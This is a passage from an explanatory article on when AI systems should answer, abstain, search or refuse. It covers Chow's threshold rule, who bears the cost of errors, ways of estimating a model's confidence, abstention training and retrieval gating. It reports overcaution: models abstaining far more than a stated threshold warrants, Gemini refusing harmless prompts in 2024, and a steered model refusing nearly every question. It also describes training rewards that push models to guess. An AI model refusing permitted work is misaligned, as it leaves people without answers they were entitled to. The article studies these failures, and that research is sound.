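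Moon then made the task easier by telling each model the probability that its answer was correct, so it only had to compare that number with the threshold. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means switching sharply at it. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did much better on this exercise, but their decisions about their own answers still hardly changed with the threshold.

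Training gave mixed results. Moon trained one model, OLMo 3, to follow thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The trained model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. Asking it to reply in a few words raised the share it answered at 0.75 from 1% to over 90%. A version trained at four thresholds did answer less as the threshold rose, but it lost this caution when asked for the same short replies.

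Moon tested only open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the threshold, but not enough. In both studies, stating the rule was much less effective than enforcing it.

A safer design applies the threshold outside the model. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested penalties from 0 to 100 and found that models rarely used their own confidence sensibly when deciding whether to abstain. At high penalties, they would have done much better if a simple program had applied the threshold to the confidence they reported. Moon tried a similar method, asking the model in a new conversation whether its answer was correct, correcting the resulting probability using labelled questions, and releasing the answer only if the corrected probability exceeded the threshold. This program answered 46% of questions at a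 threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. It clearly outscored the "I abstain" instruction at 0.5, but their scores were close at the higher thresholds.

### When the requests change

The external threshold worked less well on unfamiliar questions. When Moon fitted the probability correction on one trivia dataset, TriviaQA, and applied it to another, PopQA, the program did worse at 0.75 than if it had abstained on every question. This is a general weakness of Chow's rule. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that the rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of input.

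*Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) compares two hypotheses about an input *x*: that the classifier is right about it, or that it is wrong. Let *c*(*x*) be the probability density of *x* among inputs the classifier gets right, and *w*(*x*) the density among those it gets wrong. The selection score is the likelihood ratio *c*(*x*)/*w*(*x*), and the system answers if the ratio is high enough. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other rule that rejects the same share of right answers lets through fewer wrong ones.

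This agrees with Chow's rule when the probabilities are correct. If *A* is the classifier's overall accuracy, Bayes' theorem gives

*p*/(1 − *p*) = [*A*/(1 − *A*)] × [*c*(*x*)/*w*(*x*)].

A higher ratio always means a higher *p*, so a threshold on one is equivalent to a threshold on the other. Chow's threshold becomes *c*(*x*)/*w*(*x*) > [(*L* − *d*)/*d*] × [(1 − *A*)/*A*]. The ratio is useful because a system can estimate it without relying on the classifier's confidence score, which is often too high or too low.

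One of Heng and Soh's methods splits labelled examples into those the classifier got right and those it got wrong. A neural network represents each example as a vector. The method scores a new input by its distance to its nearest neighbours in each group, and the score is high if the input is close to past successes and far from past failures. Another method fits bell-shaped distributions to the two groups. Both work best when combined with a measure of how far the classifier's top label scores above the runner-up.

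Heng and Soh focused mainly on covariate shift, where the inputs look different from the training data but the labels stay the same, as when a classifier trained on photographs of cats has to recognise paintings of cats. They tested an image classifier on seven collections, six of which mixed familiar photographs with shifted images such as sketches. The usual confidence score, the probability of the top label, had an average area under the risk-coverage curve of 0.084. Using the top label's lead over the runner-up instead reduced this to 0.057, and combining that lead with the nearest-neighbour method reduced it to 0.050. On product reviews with a similar shift, the best combination only reduced the area from 0.139 to 0.136.

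The formula treats familiar and shifted inputs the same way, so it needs no separate detector for unusual ones. But Heng and Soh estimate the ratio from training examples, so the estimate helps with paintings only if the classifier's mistakes on paintings resemble its mistakes on photographs. An input far from both groups is about equally far from each, so its nearest-neighbour score is neutral and gives no warning. This could happen with a portrait of a mayor unlike anyone in the examples. Heng and Soh tested only classifiers and left generative models to future work.

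### Who sets the cost

All these rules take *L* as given, but someone has to choose it. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI had published only a ranking, with a correct answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last. Any penalty above zero is consistent with that ranking, so it can't determine a threshold. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier version of their paper, says the ideal penalty might reflect real-world harm but calls this impractical, because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. It accepts somewhat arbitrary thresholds. Those are reasonable for an exam that tests whether a model can follow them, but a newspaper needs a penalty that reflects the damage a false picture would do.

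If nobody chooses a penalty for wrong answers, the model's training sets one by default. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that without a stated threshold, Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, tended to abstain only when its confidence fell below 38.6%. In the exam version of Chow's rule, this corresponds to a penalty of about 0.63. A wrong answer therefore loses less than a right answer gains, which few editors would accept for a front-page story.

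The person making the request may also be the wrong person to set *L*. Suppose a blogger wants a picture of a councillor accused of fraud, and the generator draws a face that closely resembles an innocent colleague. Correcting the post might cost the blogger 5. If the router counts only that cost, it generates the picture, since 5 is below the first switch point of about 7. If the harm to the colleague is 400, the full cost is 405 and the request should go to a human. A user who requests a fake photograph of the mayor taking a bribe bears no cost from the falsehood, because they want the image to be false.

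The operator has to include harm to people who don't use the system and can't be asked when it estimates *L*, the cost of an error. It has little incentive to do so, since it loses customers when it declines requests and may never hear from someone whose face it misused. A law or an outside standard could set a minimum for *L*, though a regulator would find it just as hard to estimate.

Some harms are hard to price. Suppose a false flood picture could cause 1,000,000 in damage by sending rescuers to the wrong street. With the fees in the earlier example, human review is cheaper than declining only if the human's error rate is below 1 in 200,000. No ordinary trial could establish such a low rate, so the decision would rest on a guess.

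Adding up costs can also ignore who bears them. Suppose 1,000 people want pictures and declining costs each of them 10, while generating all the pictures is certain to defame one person at a cost of 5,000. The total cost of declining is 10,000, so the expected-cost rule favours generating them. The person defamed gets none of the benefit and never agreed to the trade. A high enough *L* would change the answer in this case, but for any finite *L*, enough satisfied users would outweigh the harm.

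### Fixed prohibitions

Operators can instead forbid certain outputs regardless of expected cost. Under the Associated Press's rule against AI-generated photos, for example, editors don't have to estimate whether a particular fake would be harmless, and outsiders can check compliance without knowing what anyone believed about *p*. A prohibition is also harder to evade. A user can lower *L* by saying that the mayor's portrait is for a birthday card, but this achieves nothing if the system never makes realistic pictures of living politicians. Moon found that stated stakes barely affected some models' decisions, so blocking an action in ordinary software is safer than telling the model that the stakes are high.

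Defenders of the cost rule can reply that a prohibition sets *L* implicitly, because refusing every request in a category has the same effect as setting *L* so high that no achievable error rate would justify an output. Someone still has to decide which categories to prohibit. Prohibitions can also block legitimate requests. A ban on realistic pictures of living politicians would block a museum's clearly labelled reconstruction as well as a fake bribery photograph.

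Software also has to recognise the forbidden requests, and it makes mistakes, as Gemini did when it refused harmless prompts in 2024. Making a detector less sensitive would reduce such refusals but let more violations through. To set its sensitivity, the operator has to weigh the harm of a wrongful refusal against the harm of a missed violation, the kind of comparison used in Chow's rule.

This reply is right about the costs, but it does not show that a router should compare costs for every request. A prohibition makes most sense where the category is easy to recognise, refusals do little damage and nobody can estimate the harm credibly. The operator can then remove the forbidden actions and let the router choose the remaining action with the lowest cost. If the newspaper in the earlier example prohibits generation, a request with *L* = 1 goes to retrieval at a cost of 0.53 instead of generation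 at 0.10, an increase of 0.43.

The operator should record these refusals separately from abstentions caused by uncertainty, as Ravikumar does when scoring benchmarks. If a router's log mixed the two, a rise in refusals could mean either that the policy had become stricter or that the system's confidence in its facts had fallen.

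## Measuring whether the model knows the answer

Chow's rule and the cost comparison both depend on *p*, the probability that an answer is right. A language model doesn't supply *p* with its answer, so the system has to estimate it. Suppose a local paper asks when the mayor of a small town took office and the model replies "2019". The router could estimate *p* from the probabilities of the tokens, the consistency of repeated answers, the model's own assessment, or the activity inside the network.

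An estimate of *p* can be badly calibrated, as when only 60% of the answers with a score of 90% are right, or it can rank answers badly, so that wrong answers often score higher than right ones. An operator can recalibrate the scores against results on labelled questions, but this usually leaves the ranking unchanged. Researchers often measure ranking by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

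### Token probability

The signal that takes the least extra compute is the probability of the answer, which comes from numbers the model already computes as it writes. The model computes the probability of each possible next token from scores called logits. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. For example, if "20" has a probability of 0.9 and "19" then has a probability of 0.5, "2019" has a probability of 0.45.

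The probability a model assigns to an answer is the probability of that exact wording. "2019" and "She took office in 2019" state the same fact but split the probability between them, so a model that has learned the year can still give each wording a low probability. A popular misconception can have a high probability because it appears often in the training text.

Raw token probabilities can also be much too extreme. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, a Google DeepMind paper, tested GPT-4o on factual questions with four options and had to divide the logits by 4.1 to calibrate its probabilities. If two options have logits 8 apart, this division lowers the favourite's probability from 99.97% to 88%. GPT-4o's calibrated confidence had an AUROC of 0.90, but the same kind of measure reached only 0.62 for Gemma 3 27B. An operator therefore has to test this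 signal on each model before relying on it.

### Agreement among repeated answers

A system can also ask the same question several times, sampling tokens with some randomness, and compare the answers. A model that has learned the mayor's first year in office should usually repeat it, while one that is guessing should give several different years. The check that Kalai and colleagues applied to Gemini 3 Pro, abstaining if two answers disagreed, is a version that needs little compute. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) reviews SelfCheckGPT, which checks the consistency of whole passages in this way.

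Differences in wording would make these comparisons misleading. Semantic entropy, a measure developed by Farquhar and colleagues, therefore groups answers by meaning before it measures how spread out they are. In its simplest form, if a share *sᵢ* of the answers falls in group *i*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *sᵢ* log₂ *sᵢ*.

Suppose the model gives ten differently worded answers about the mayor. Six mean 2019, three mean 2021 and one means 2016. Then

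*H* = −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.442 + 0.521 + 0.332 ≈ 1.30 bits.

If all ten answers meant 2019, the entropy would be 0. Without grouping by meaning, ten differently worded answers would give log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits whether or not their meanings agreed, so the system could not distinguish a confident model from one that was guessing.

An entropy of 0 shows only that the answers are consistent. If a widely copied article gives the wrong year, the model may repeat it in all ten answers. Terven and colleagues note that any method based on agreement can miss consistent errors of this kind. The method also takes about ten times as much computation as generating a single answer, and the component that groups the answers by meaning can make mistakes.

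### Asking the model

The system can instead show the model its own answer and ask whether it is true. It then compares the logits for the tokens "True" and "False", a measure called P(True). If *z* is the first logit minus the second, the estimate is

*p* = 1/(1 + e^−(α*z* + β)).

The raw version sets α = 1 and β = 0. Terven and colleagues tested it with Qwen3-14B, an open model, on 2,000 TriviaQA questions, releasing an answer only if *p* exceeded a threshold of 0.65 or 0.85. Averaged over the two thresholds, the raw version released answers to 71.0% of questions, and 35.7% of the released answers were wrong. They then fitted α and β on 500 labelled questions, which reduced the share of questions answered to 20.2% and the error rate among released answers to 23.0%. At the stricter threshold, the corrected filter released answers to only two of the 2,000 questions. The correction made the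 values of *p* more realistic, but the AUROC was still 0.779, so the filter was no better at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones.

Asking the model to state its confidence in words or numbers is simpler but tends to work less well. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, four models rated their answers on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than calibrated token probabilities did. Training can make stated confidence almost useless. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained with rewards for correct answers alone. On a comparison set of questions, its stated confidence averaged 1.00 when it was right and 0.98 when it was wrong.

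### Reading the network's activity

As a network processes a question, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small model, often just a weighted sum, that uses these numbers to predict, for example, whether the answer will be right. It can run before the network writes a word, so the router could skip generation if the probe predicts a wrong answer.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found a pattern of activity in a small Gemma model that predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73. The same pattern appears when the model processes text about missing information, such as a news report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. In the larger Gemma 3 27B, the probes in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59. They predicted the model's confidence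 much better, explaining 58% of the variation in calibrated token probability and 39% of the variation in stated confidence. An internal signal that predicts a model's confidence can therefore be a poor guide to whether its answer is correct.

Probes also have to be rebuilt for each new model, and they require access to the activations, which companies that sell a model through an online interface don't usually provide.

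### Familiar names

The best-understood internal signal concerns names. Ferrando and colleagues collected basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and asked two Gemma 2 models for facts about them. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got every fact wrong. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. For each direction, they took the share of known entities that activated it and subtracted the share of unknown entities that did.

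Some directions were active almost only for known entities, or almost only for unknown ones, across all four entity types. One was active for LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*, and another for an invented player called Wilson Brown, the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the non-existent film *20 Angry Men*. The unknown-entity directions were also more active for 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

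To test whether these directions affect behaviour, the researchers added them to the activations while the model answered questions. Adding the unknown-entity direction made the 2-billion-parameter Gemma refuse almost every question, including one about a well-known basketball player. Removing that direction from the model's weights sharply reduced refusals. Adding the known-entity direction could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown. Attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, partly explains these effects. The unknown-entity direction weakened attention to the name, which made the model retrieve less information about it.

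The effects were weaker in two larger models, and the added vectors were about twice the size of the activations. The results show that the directions can control refusal, but it is less clear how much they contribute at their ordinary strength.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead to an "I can't answer" response are active by default. When a question is about someone the model knows well, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known entities suppress these default features and the model answers. The name "Michael Batkin" doesn't suppress them, so the model declines. When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features, Claude quite consistently replied that Batkin plays chess. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the computation,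 even for short prompts.

This mechanism can fail when a name is common enough in the training text to suppress the default refusal but the model never learned the requested fact. Anthropic found that this happens even when researchers do not intervene in the model, and that the model then makes up a plausible answer. In one case, Claude credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper he did not write. When asked about a less well-known researcher, it answered that it could not confidently name a paper.

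The mayor of a small town could easily fall into this middle group. A few dozen local articles might make her name familiar to the model without teaching it the year she took office. Her name might also look familiar because a famous footballer shares it. Ferrando and colleagues discarded entities about which a model got only one fact right, so the clean separation they report doesn't cover the cases a router most needs to catch. A router can search or abstain when a name is unfamiliar, but it should not let the model answer just because a name is familiar. It also has to test each claim separately, because a model may get the mayor's party right and her first year in office wrong.

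### Whether confidence controls abstention

A model could have an internal confidence signal without using it to decide whether to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested this in four phases with GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. The researchers took difficult factual questions from SimpleQA and converted them to multiple choice.

In the first phase, the models had to choose one of four answers to each question, and the researchers recorded their confidence. GPT-4o got 63.7% of 1,000 questions right. The second phase repeated the questions with a fifth option, abstaining, and a warning that it is better to be safe than sorry. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them. Its confidence in the first phase predicted these abstentions with a standardised effect of 0.99, about ten times that of the question's difficulty, its wording or the availability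 of outside information. A rise of 10 percentage points in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points, and GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

The third phase tested whether confidence causally affects abstention in Gemma. The researchers subtracted the average activations on low-confidence questions from those on high-confidence questions to get a vector, which they added to or subtracted from the model's activations while it answered 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of the questions with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. In a statistical breakdown, changes in confidence accounted for 67% of the effect, and changes in how the model acted on a given level of confidence accounted for 26%. However, the researchers had defined high confidence as a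 large gap between the best answer's probability and the probability of abstaining, so the vector already contained some information about abstention. This probably makes the effect look more like a pure effect of confidence than it is.

In the last phase, the prompt stated a confidence threshold for answering, between 0 and 100%. GPT-4o's confidence and the stated threshold had effects of similar size on whether it abstained (1.09 and 1.03). But GPT-4o was far too cautious. At 80% confidence, it abstained half the time when the threshold was only about 46%.

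The experiments are good evidence that confidence influences abstention, but they give weaker support for leaving the decision to the model. When GPT-4o abstained on more than half the questions, its accuracy on the rest rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.90 implies that a program releasing the same number of answers, starting with those of highest calibrated confidence, would get about 94% of them right. This estimate is rough, but the gap is large. Gemma shows a similar weakness. When steering raised the share of questions it answered from 33.5% to 93%, its accuracy on them fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, so the questions it had declined were not much harder for it than those it had answered.

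### The most accurate model and the best abstainer

Public benchmarks now measure knowledge and abstention separately. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) defines a model's hallucination rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly out of all those it doesn't answer correctly, so it can be high even if the model makes few errors overall. The net score works as it did in the first version of the benchmark, with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

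At the start of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Fable 5.1 with 46. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Carbon at 11%. The remaining figures for Fable 5.1 and Carbon follow approximately from these results:

| | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score | Score if an error loses 3 points |
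|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 11% | 54 | 45 |

Fable 5.1 gives more right answers than Carbon, but when it doesn't have the answer, it usually gives a wrong one. It is the better choice for a quiz with no penalty for wrong answers. A router that can send unanswered questions to a search engine would do better with Carbon, because a confident wrong answer wouldn't trigger a search the way a refusal would.

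A low hallucination rate does not show that a model knows the answers, because a model that refuses every question has a rate of 0%. On the benchmark's earlier version, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

### Training for abstention

Reinforcement learning can reward guessing, just as the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticised do. The model produces several replies, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, even an unlikely guess scores higher on average than "I don't know".

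Terven and colleagues compared this reward with one that penalises errors. For a threshold τ, the second reward gives 1 − τ for a right answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, so the expected reward for answering is positive only if *p* > τ. In an early experiment, they trained Qwen3-14B with each reward and scored both versions with the second reward on 2,000 new TriviaQA questions. The version trained with the penalty averaged 0.034 points per question, while the other averaged −0.133, which is worse than abstaining every time.

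Later attempts to improve this training varied the number of replies the algorithm compared, the range of thresholds in training and whether the penalty changed with the threshold. None had a consistent benefit, because the direction of each effect differed among three training runs. One difficulty is that the algorithm compares each reply's reward with the average of the others. If every reply to a question gives an answer rather than abstaining, a higher threshold τ lowers all their rewards equally, so the differences between them don't change. The model can then learn how heavily errors are penalized only from questions on which some of its replies abstain.

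Training a separate selector worked better. The researchers left the answering model alone and trained an adapted copy to predict which of 8,000 sampled answers were right. Both the selector and the calibrated P(True) filter then judged the same answers to the TriviaQA test:

| Threshold | Method | Questions answered | Wrong among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | P(True) filter | 40.2% | 23.0% |
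| 0.65 | Trained selector | about 41% | 16.2% |
| 0.85 | P(True) filter | 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.85 | Trained selector | 20.9% | 11.3% |

Across both thresholds, average coverage rose from 20.2% to 30.9% and the error rate fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. At the 0.85 threshold, the selector allowed a fifth of the questions to be answered, whereas the filter had allowed almost none.

Only part of the gain carried over to NQ-Open, a different set of questions. The selector still beat the filter on average, but 43.0% of the answers it released were marked wrong, and it scored slightly below a system that always abstains. Some of these answers were marked wrong only because the grading program required an exact match with a list of accepted answers. A human review of 150 responses from both datasets found 40 correct ones that the program had marked wrong. Correcting the reviewed cases brought the NQ-Open score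 close to zero but did not establish a benefit. A newsroom would therefore have to train and test a selector on its own kinds of request.

Luo and colleagues trained the answering model itself, but rewarded it for ranking its answers well. They argue that calibration is the wrong target for selective prediction. A model that is right 60% of the time and states 60% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Their method, RLSR, sorts a batch of *N* answers from least to most confident. The answer at position *r* gains or loses

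1/*N* + 1/(*N* − 1) + … + 1/(*N* − *r* + 1),

depending on whether it is right. In a batch of five, the least confident answer is worth 0.2 and the most confident about 2.28. The model therefore loses little by a hesitant error and a great deal by a confident one.

On questions similar to its training data, Qwen2.5-7B trained with RLSR was right on 66.0% of the tenth of answers in which it was most confident, compared with 45.5% after training for correctness alone and 53.5% after training for correctness and calibration. RLSR was worse calibrated than training for correctness and calibration, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.24 compared with 0.05, which supports the argument that calibration and selection are different goals. RLSR's advantage in selection also held on six other sets of questions, where training for correctness alone made selection worse than before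 training.

The absolute results were still modest. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Luo and colleagues looked for a confidence threshold that would give at least 75% accuracy. The RLSR model answered only 3.0% of the test questions and got 78.9% of those right (about 30 out of 38). With so few answers, its true accuracy could well be below the target. A router using this model would have to send the other 97% elsewhere.

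### Image generators

A language model can write "I don't know" with the same vocabulary it uses for answers. A diffusion model has no equivalent output, so unless a developer adds a way to refuse, it will return a portrait of a mayor without warning that the face may be wrong. Some image generators produce pictures token by token, but their token probabilities apply to pieces of an image. A low probability may reflect the many possible arrangements of leaves behind the mayor rather than uncertainty about her face.

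*Towards Understanding and Quantifying Uncertainty for Text-to-Image Generation* (Franchi et al., 2024) introduces PUNC, a method for measuring uncertainty from the finished picture. A vision-language model describes the picture, and PUNC compares the description with the prompt. Recall measures how much of the prompt reappears in the description, and precision measures how much of the description was in the prompt. PUNC uses the two to distinguish uncertainty that comes from a vague prompt from uncertainty that comes from gaps in the generator's knowledge.

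PUNC could expose a generator that doesn't know what an *alebrije* is. If the generator draws an ordinary green dragon, the description will probably omit the word and recall will fall. It is harder to detect an image of the wrong person. If the prompt asks for the mayor outside the town hall, a description of a woman in a dark suit outside a public building matches it fairly well, even if the woman is a stranger. PUNC can detect the error only if the model that writes the description can recognise the mayor, who may be missing from that model's training images too.

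The system could use repeated sampling, generating ten portraits from different starting noise and comparing them with face-recognition software. Ten different faces would be strong evidence that the generator hasn't learned the mayor's face. Ten similar faces would be weaker evidence that it has, because it might produce the same generic mayor each time or have confused her with someone of the same name. The system should also compare only what the request requires to be true. If a user asks for a dragon in the style of Van Gogh, only the style has to be accurate. The user may want the dragons to vary, but a system that measured variation across the whole picture would wrongly count that variety as a lack of knowledge.

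Many products put a language model in front of the image generator. If the router queried that model about its knowledge of the mayor, the answer would be little help in predicting whether the generator can produce an accurate portrait of her. A language model can learn from text when she was elected, which party she belongs to and what she said about the flood, without any data on what she looks like.

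## Deciding when to look something up, and when the evidence is enough

A model that hasn't learned when the mayor took office can probably find the date on the town's website. A router that can search text must therefore also decide whether to look anything up (the search gate) and whether the results support an answer (the evidence gate). A mistake at the search gate wastes a search or leaves the model guessing. Mistakes at the evidence gate can be worse for a newsroom, because the wrong answer then comes with a source.

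### Searching only for obscure subjects

One simple rule is to search only when a question is about a subject few people read about. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about facts such as who directed a film. They measured each subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. Ten models answered from memory. They were generally more accurate on popular subjects, and larger models improved mainly on those subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, GPT-3 got 19% right and a model with 6 billion parameters got about 15%.

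The researchers then added the best-matching Wikipedia passage to each question. With the passage, a model with 2.7 billion parameters beat unaided GPT-3 on the least popular questions. Adding the passage corrected GPT-3's answers to 17% of all questions but made its right answers wrong on another 10%, a net gain of 7 points. On popular subjects, retrieval could lower a large model's accuracy, because the model could often answer correctly without the passage, and the passage could lead it to a wrong answer.

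Mallen and colleagues therefore searched only when the subject's popularity, measured by page views, was below a threshold. This improved results on PopQA by up to 10% and halved the cost of using GPT-3. The method needs no access to the model's internals, and it would correctly trigger a search for a question about a small-town mayor. But page views have the same weakness as familiar names, since they reflect how popular the subject is, not how well known the requested fact is. Even for GPT-3, the correlation between popularity and accuracy was only about 0.4.

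### Other triggers for a search

FLARE, a method from 2023, checks the model's confidence in each sentence it drafts and searches when that confidence is low. Suppose the model is writing a profile of the mayor and drafts "She took office in 2019". If every token has a high probability, the sentence stays. If the year has a low probability, the system uses the draft to form a search query, retrieves passages and has the model rewrite the sentence. So FLARE can look up the mayor's first year in office without looking up her party. But like any method based on token probabilities, it misses errors that the model makes with high confidence.

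Self-RAG, also from 2023, trains the model to request searches. Its developers added special tokens to the model's vocabulary and used a second model to insert them into the training texts. When the trained model produces the retrieval token, the system runs a search. For each passage retrieved, the model writes a continuation and adds tokens that grade whether the passage is relevant, whether it supports the continuation and how useful the result is. The system keeps the continuation with the best combined grade, and an operator can give extra weight to the grade for support. Self-RAG thus checks the evidence as well as the need for a search, but the same model writes the answer and grades it.

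Adaptive-RAG (2024) uses a separate classifier to decide when to look something up. *AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) summarises the classifier as choosing between no retrieval, one retrieval and repeated retrieval according to the complexity of the question. To label training questions, its developers tried all three strategies and recorded the simplest one that gave a right answer. A question about the capital of France needs no search. A question about a mayor's first year in office needs one, and a question about the party of the mayor's predecessor may need two, since the system first has to find out who the predecessor was. The classifier reads only the question, so it has to infer from the wording whether the model is likely to have the answer.

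### Search policies trained by reinforcement learning

Newer systems learn by trial and error when to search. In Search-R1, a model can call a search engine while it reasons, and training rewards it only if its final answer is right. Lin and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter version on seven sets of questions. It got 39.4% right, compared with 27.6% for a model trained without search. But it searched for every question, including the 27.6% it could have answered from memory, because the reward did not penalize unnecessary searches.

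One way to reduce searching is to penalize each search. In one version, a right answer earned 1 point minus 0.05 per search, and a wrong answer earned nothing. The models searched less, but they often skipped searches they needed.

AdaSearch, the researchers' own method, trains the two skills in separate stages. In the first stage, the model practises answering from memory under one prompt and with search under another. The researchers then sample several answers to each training question from memory. If at least half are right, they label the question as needing no search. In the second stage, the model learns to reason about whether it can answer a question from memory and to predict this label. At run time, the model makes this prediction first, which determines whether it receives the memory prompt or the search prompt.

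These are the results for two models with 3 billion parameters. The last column gives the accuracy of the answers for which the model skipped the search:

| Model | Training | Right overall | Right when it skipped the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Search-R1 | 38.1% | (almost never skipped) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Charge for searches | 33.2% | 36.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | AdaSearch | 36.0% | 45.1% |
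| Llama-3.2-3B | Search-R1 | 40.7% | (almost never skipped) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Charge for searches | 36.2% | 41.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AdaSearch | 39.0% | 53.0% |

AdaSearch made 34% to 38% fewer searches than Search-R1 and lost about 2 points of accuracy, which may be a good bargain for a trivia app. It is a poor one for a newspaper, because about half of the answers that the model chose to give from memory were wrong. (The marking required an exact match with a listed answer, so the true figure is probably somewhat better.)

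The 50% cutoff in the training labels helps explain this. In the earlier example of routing costs, retrieving first cost 0.5 and was wrong 3% of the time. With those figures, relying on a memory that is right half the time makes sense only if an error costs less than about 1.06. When Lin and colleagues raised the cutoff, the model searched more and its accuracy rose. An operator could therefore set the cutoff according to the cost of an error, though changing it would require retraining the model. The largest model tested had 7 billion parameters. Larger models hold more facts, so they could probably skip more searches safely.

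### What counts as sufficient context

After a search returns results, the evidence gate has to check whether they are enough to answer the question. A passage can be relevant but insufficient. For example, if the question is when the mayor took office, an article about her flood response may not include the date.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024; ICLR 2025) defines sufficiency without requiring the right answer in advance. The context retrieved for a question is sufficient if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in it. A plausible answer is one of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace. The context is insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory.

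One of their examples asks which country Ali lives in. The context "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille, since no train runs from Texas to France. The reader may combine facts in this way, but may not supply connections that the context lacks. For example, a passage saying that the mayor's mother was born in the town doesn't establish where the mayor was born.

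The definition allows the context to be wrong. If the only article the search finds gives 2017 as the mayor's first year in office, and the true year is 2019, the context is still sufficient. A test that runs before anybody has the true answer cannot avoid this, but it means a system can pass the evidence gate with a false source.

To label contexts automatically, the researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the definition and one worked example. It was right on 93% of 115 difficult cases that people had labelled. FLAMe, a smaller model that is cheaper to run, was right on 87.8%. FLAMe can read only short texts, so the researchers split each context into chunks of 1,600 tokens and counted it as sufficient if any chunk was. This shortcut could miss an answer that needs facts from two chunks, or a contradiction between them.

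Abstaining whenever the context is insufficient would discard many good answers, because the leading models in the study answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. Sometimes the model had learned the answer in training, and sometimes the passage supplied one missing step. Answering whenever the context is sufficient also fails, because models still gave wrong answers to some of those questions, and usually did so more often than they abstained.

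Joren and colleagues therefore combine the label with the model's confidence in its own answer. They fit a logistic regression, which can be written as

*P*(right) = 1/(1 + e^−(*ac* + *bs* + *k*)),

where *c* is the confidence, *s* is 1 for sufficient context and 0 otherwise, and labelled examples determine *a*, *b* and *k*. The system releases an answer only if the result exceeds a threshold. Take the invented values *a* = 3, *b* = 1.5 and *k* = −2, with a threshold of 0.7. An answer with sufficient context then needs a confidence of only 0.45, while an answer without it needs 0.95. The model can still answer from memory, but it has to be much surer of itself.

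Using the label together with confidence raised the share of released answers that were right by 2% to 10% in many settings, compared with using confidence alone. The gain exceeded 10% for Gemma 27B on HotpotQA, a set of Wikipedia questions, when the system released only its best answers. On Musique, which has harder multi-step questions, the fitted value of *b* for Gemma was zero, so the label added nothing. The researchers also trained models to reply "I don't know", but these still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

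### Questions that no available source can answer

Joren's questions all had answers. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested what models do when neither the search results nor their training could have supplied an answer. It used the wiki for Minecraft, a video game that keeps gaining new items. The models could search only a 2,642-page copy of the wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025.

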